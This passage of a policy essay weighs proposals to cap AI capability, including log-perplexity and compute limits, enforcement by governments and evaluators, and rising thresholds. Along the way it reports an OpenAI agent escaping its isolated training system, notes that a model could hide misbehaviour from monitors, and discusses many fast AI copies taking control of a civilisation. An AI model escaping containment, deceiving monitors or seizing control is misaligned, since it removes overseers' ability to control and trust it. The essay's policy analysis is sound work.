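A cap on intelligence requires a unit of measurement, and there is none that everyone accepts. Pachocki proposed log-perplexity, but critics soon objected that it depends on how a company splits up its text. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) adds that how well a model predicts text cannot show what an agent will do when it has a password. He proposes testing what models can do in isolated environments and whether they stay within their permissions.

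The text-splitting problem has a technical solution, which Vladimir Ivanov used to test how well a cap would work. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, he examined 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He calculated that their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by 6.9 points a year if their log-perplexity had stayed the same. The scores of the best downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period.

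A cap on log-perplexity would still have allowed about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), because developers also improve models after the first stage of training. So even a fixed cap on this measure would slow progress rather than stop it. In practice it could slow progress even less, since companies that could not improve the first stage would put more effort into the later ones.

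Companies might also cheat. Ivanov points out that a model gets an infinitely bad score if it never writes the letter Z, however capable it is. An inspector would notice that trick, but there could be subtler ones.

Aguirre's caps on computing avoid some of these problems, because computing is much easier to define. But algorithms keep getting more efficient. If they cut the computing needed for a given performance threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, after five years a company could achieve under the cap what would take 243 times as much computing today. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the perplexity proposal, thinks log-perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing alone, since it reflects these gains in efficiency, but is unsure that it is exactly the right measure.

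OpenAI's first threshold depends on whether people can monitor the models, so it does not need a unit of intelligence. This seems the most practical part of the proposal. However, when a monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may be behaving well or hiding something, and a more intelligent model would be better at hiding it.

### Who could enforce a cap

Newton argues that no company or country can impose a cap alone, and that the current US government actively opposes one. If a company restrains its own models, its competitors can keep developing theirs. In September one of OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated computer system where the company was training it. According to Constantin, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

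Shared rules could also protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. That timing is a reason to want someone other than Amodei to set the rules, but it does not show that slowing down is a mistake. Amodei himself wants governments to make such rules law, and some agreements between companies to slow down would need government support because of competition law.

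Outside evaluators could check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic has begun to work with them, and OpenAI has said it will too. Checking other countries is harder, but Aguirre argues that it is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. His argument holds as long as so few companies make these chips and developers still need very large numbers of them.

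Vinge warned that a ban would only let someone else build superhuman machines first. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an agreement covering every country able to make or buy the chips. No such agreement exists. In the autumn, the leaders of AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that Newton describes as "morally binding", but judging by the remarks he heard at The Curve, the speakers did not think it was enough.

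### Whether a limit that rises is a limit

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, thinks OpenAI's proposal is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026). His commentary has the same title as the proposal.

He is right that the two principles set no final maximum. But whether a rising limit restrains anyone depends on how hard it is to raise. If each threshold is 10% above the one before, a hundredfold gain takes 49 thresholds. That would take 49 years if developers need a year to show that their safeguards are good enough for each threshold, but less than a year if they need only a week. OpenAI has not said how demanding the test would be, so nobody can tell how fast the limit could rise under its proposal.

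The words "relative to people" create another gap. If people's abilities include what they can do with AI tools, each new model makes people more capable and so raises the limit for the next one. A limit based on what people can do unaided would rise much more slowly, unless people enhanced their own minds, as transhumanists hope to do.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* also allows its ban to end, but few people would deny that it sets a limit. It calls for development to stop before superintelligence and to resume only with scientific agreement and public support. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, would allow some superintelligence from the start and do not say who would have to approve more.

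### What the proposals assume about the ceiling

None of these proposals depends on the strong form of the hypothesis. Only Andreessen wrote about infinity, and his argument about lives requires only that AI can become good enough to cure diseases. Neither his argument nor the case for a ban would change if intelligence had a natural ceiling a million times above the human level.

OpenAI's proposal presupposes the weak form of the hypothesis. If machines could be at most slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent people, none could be vastly beyond those people's understanding, and the later thresholds would apply to no machine.

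Aguirre can rely on a weaker assumption than that, because most of the advantages he lists are speed, memory and numbers. Even if David Deutsch is right that people can already understand anything that can be understood, a million copies of a human-level mind, each running hundreds of times faster than a human, could take control of a civilisation.

Amodei's fears about a botnet don't depend on either form of the hypothesis, since thousands of agents with the skills of good human hackers might be enough to cause the harm he describes. His speed limit matters more the longer self-improvement can continue, so the case for it is stronger if the weak form is true.

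Supporters of a ban need only think that the weak form might be true. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the harm from a ban would be the useful research it stopped. A broad cap on computing would stop more of that research than a narrow ban on systems that exceed people at nearly everything.
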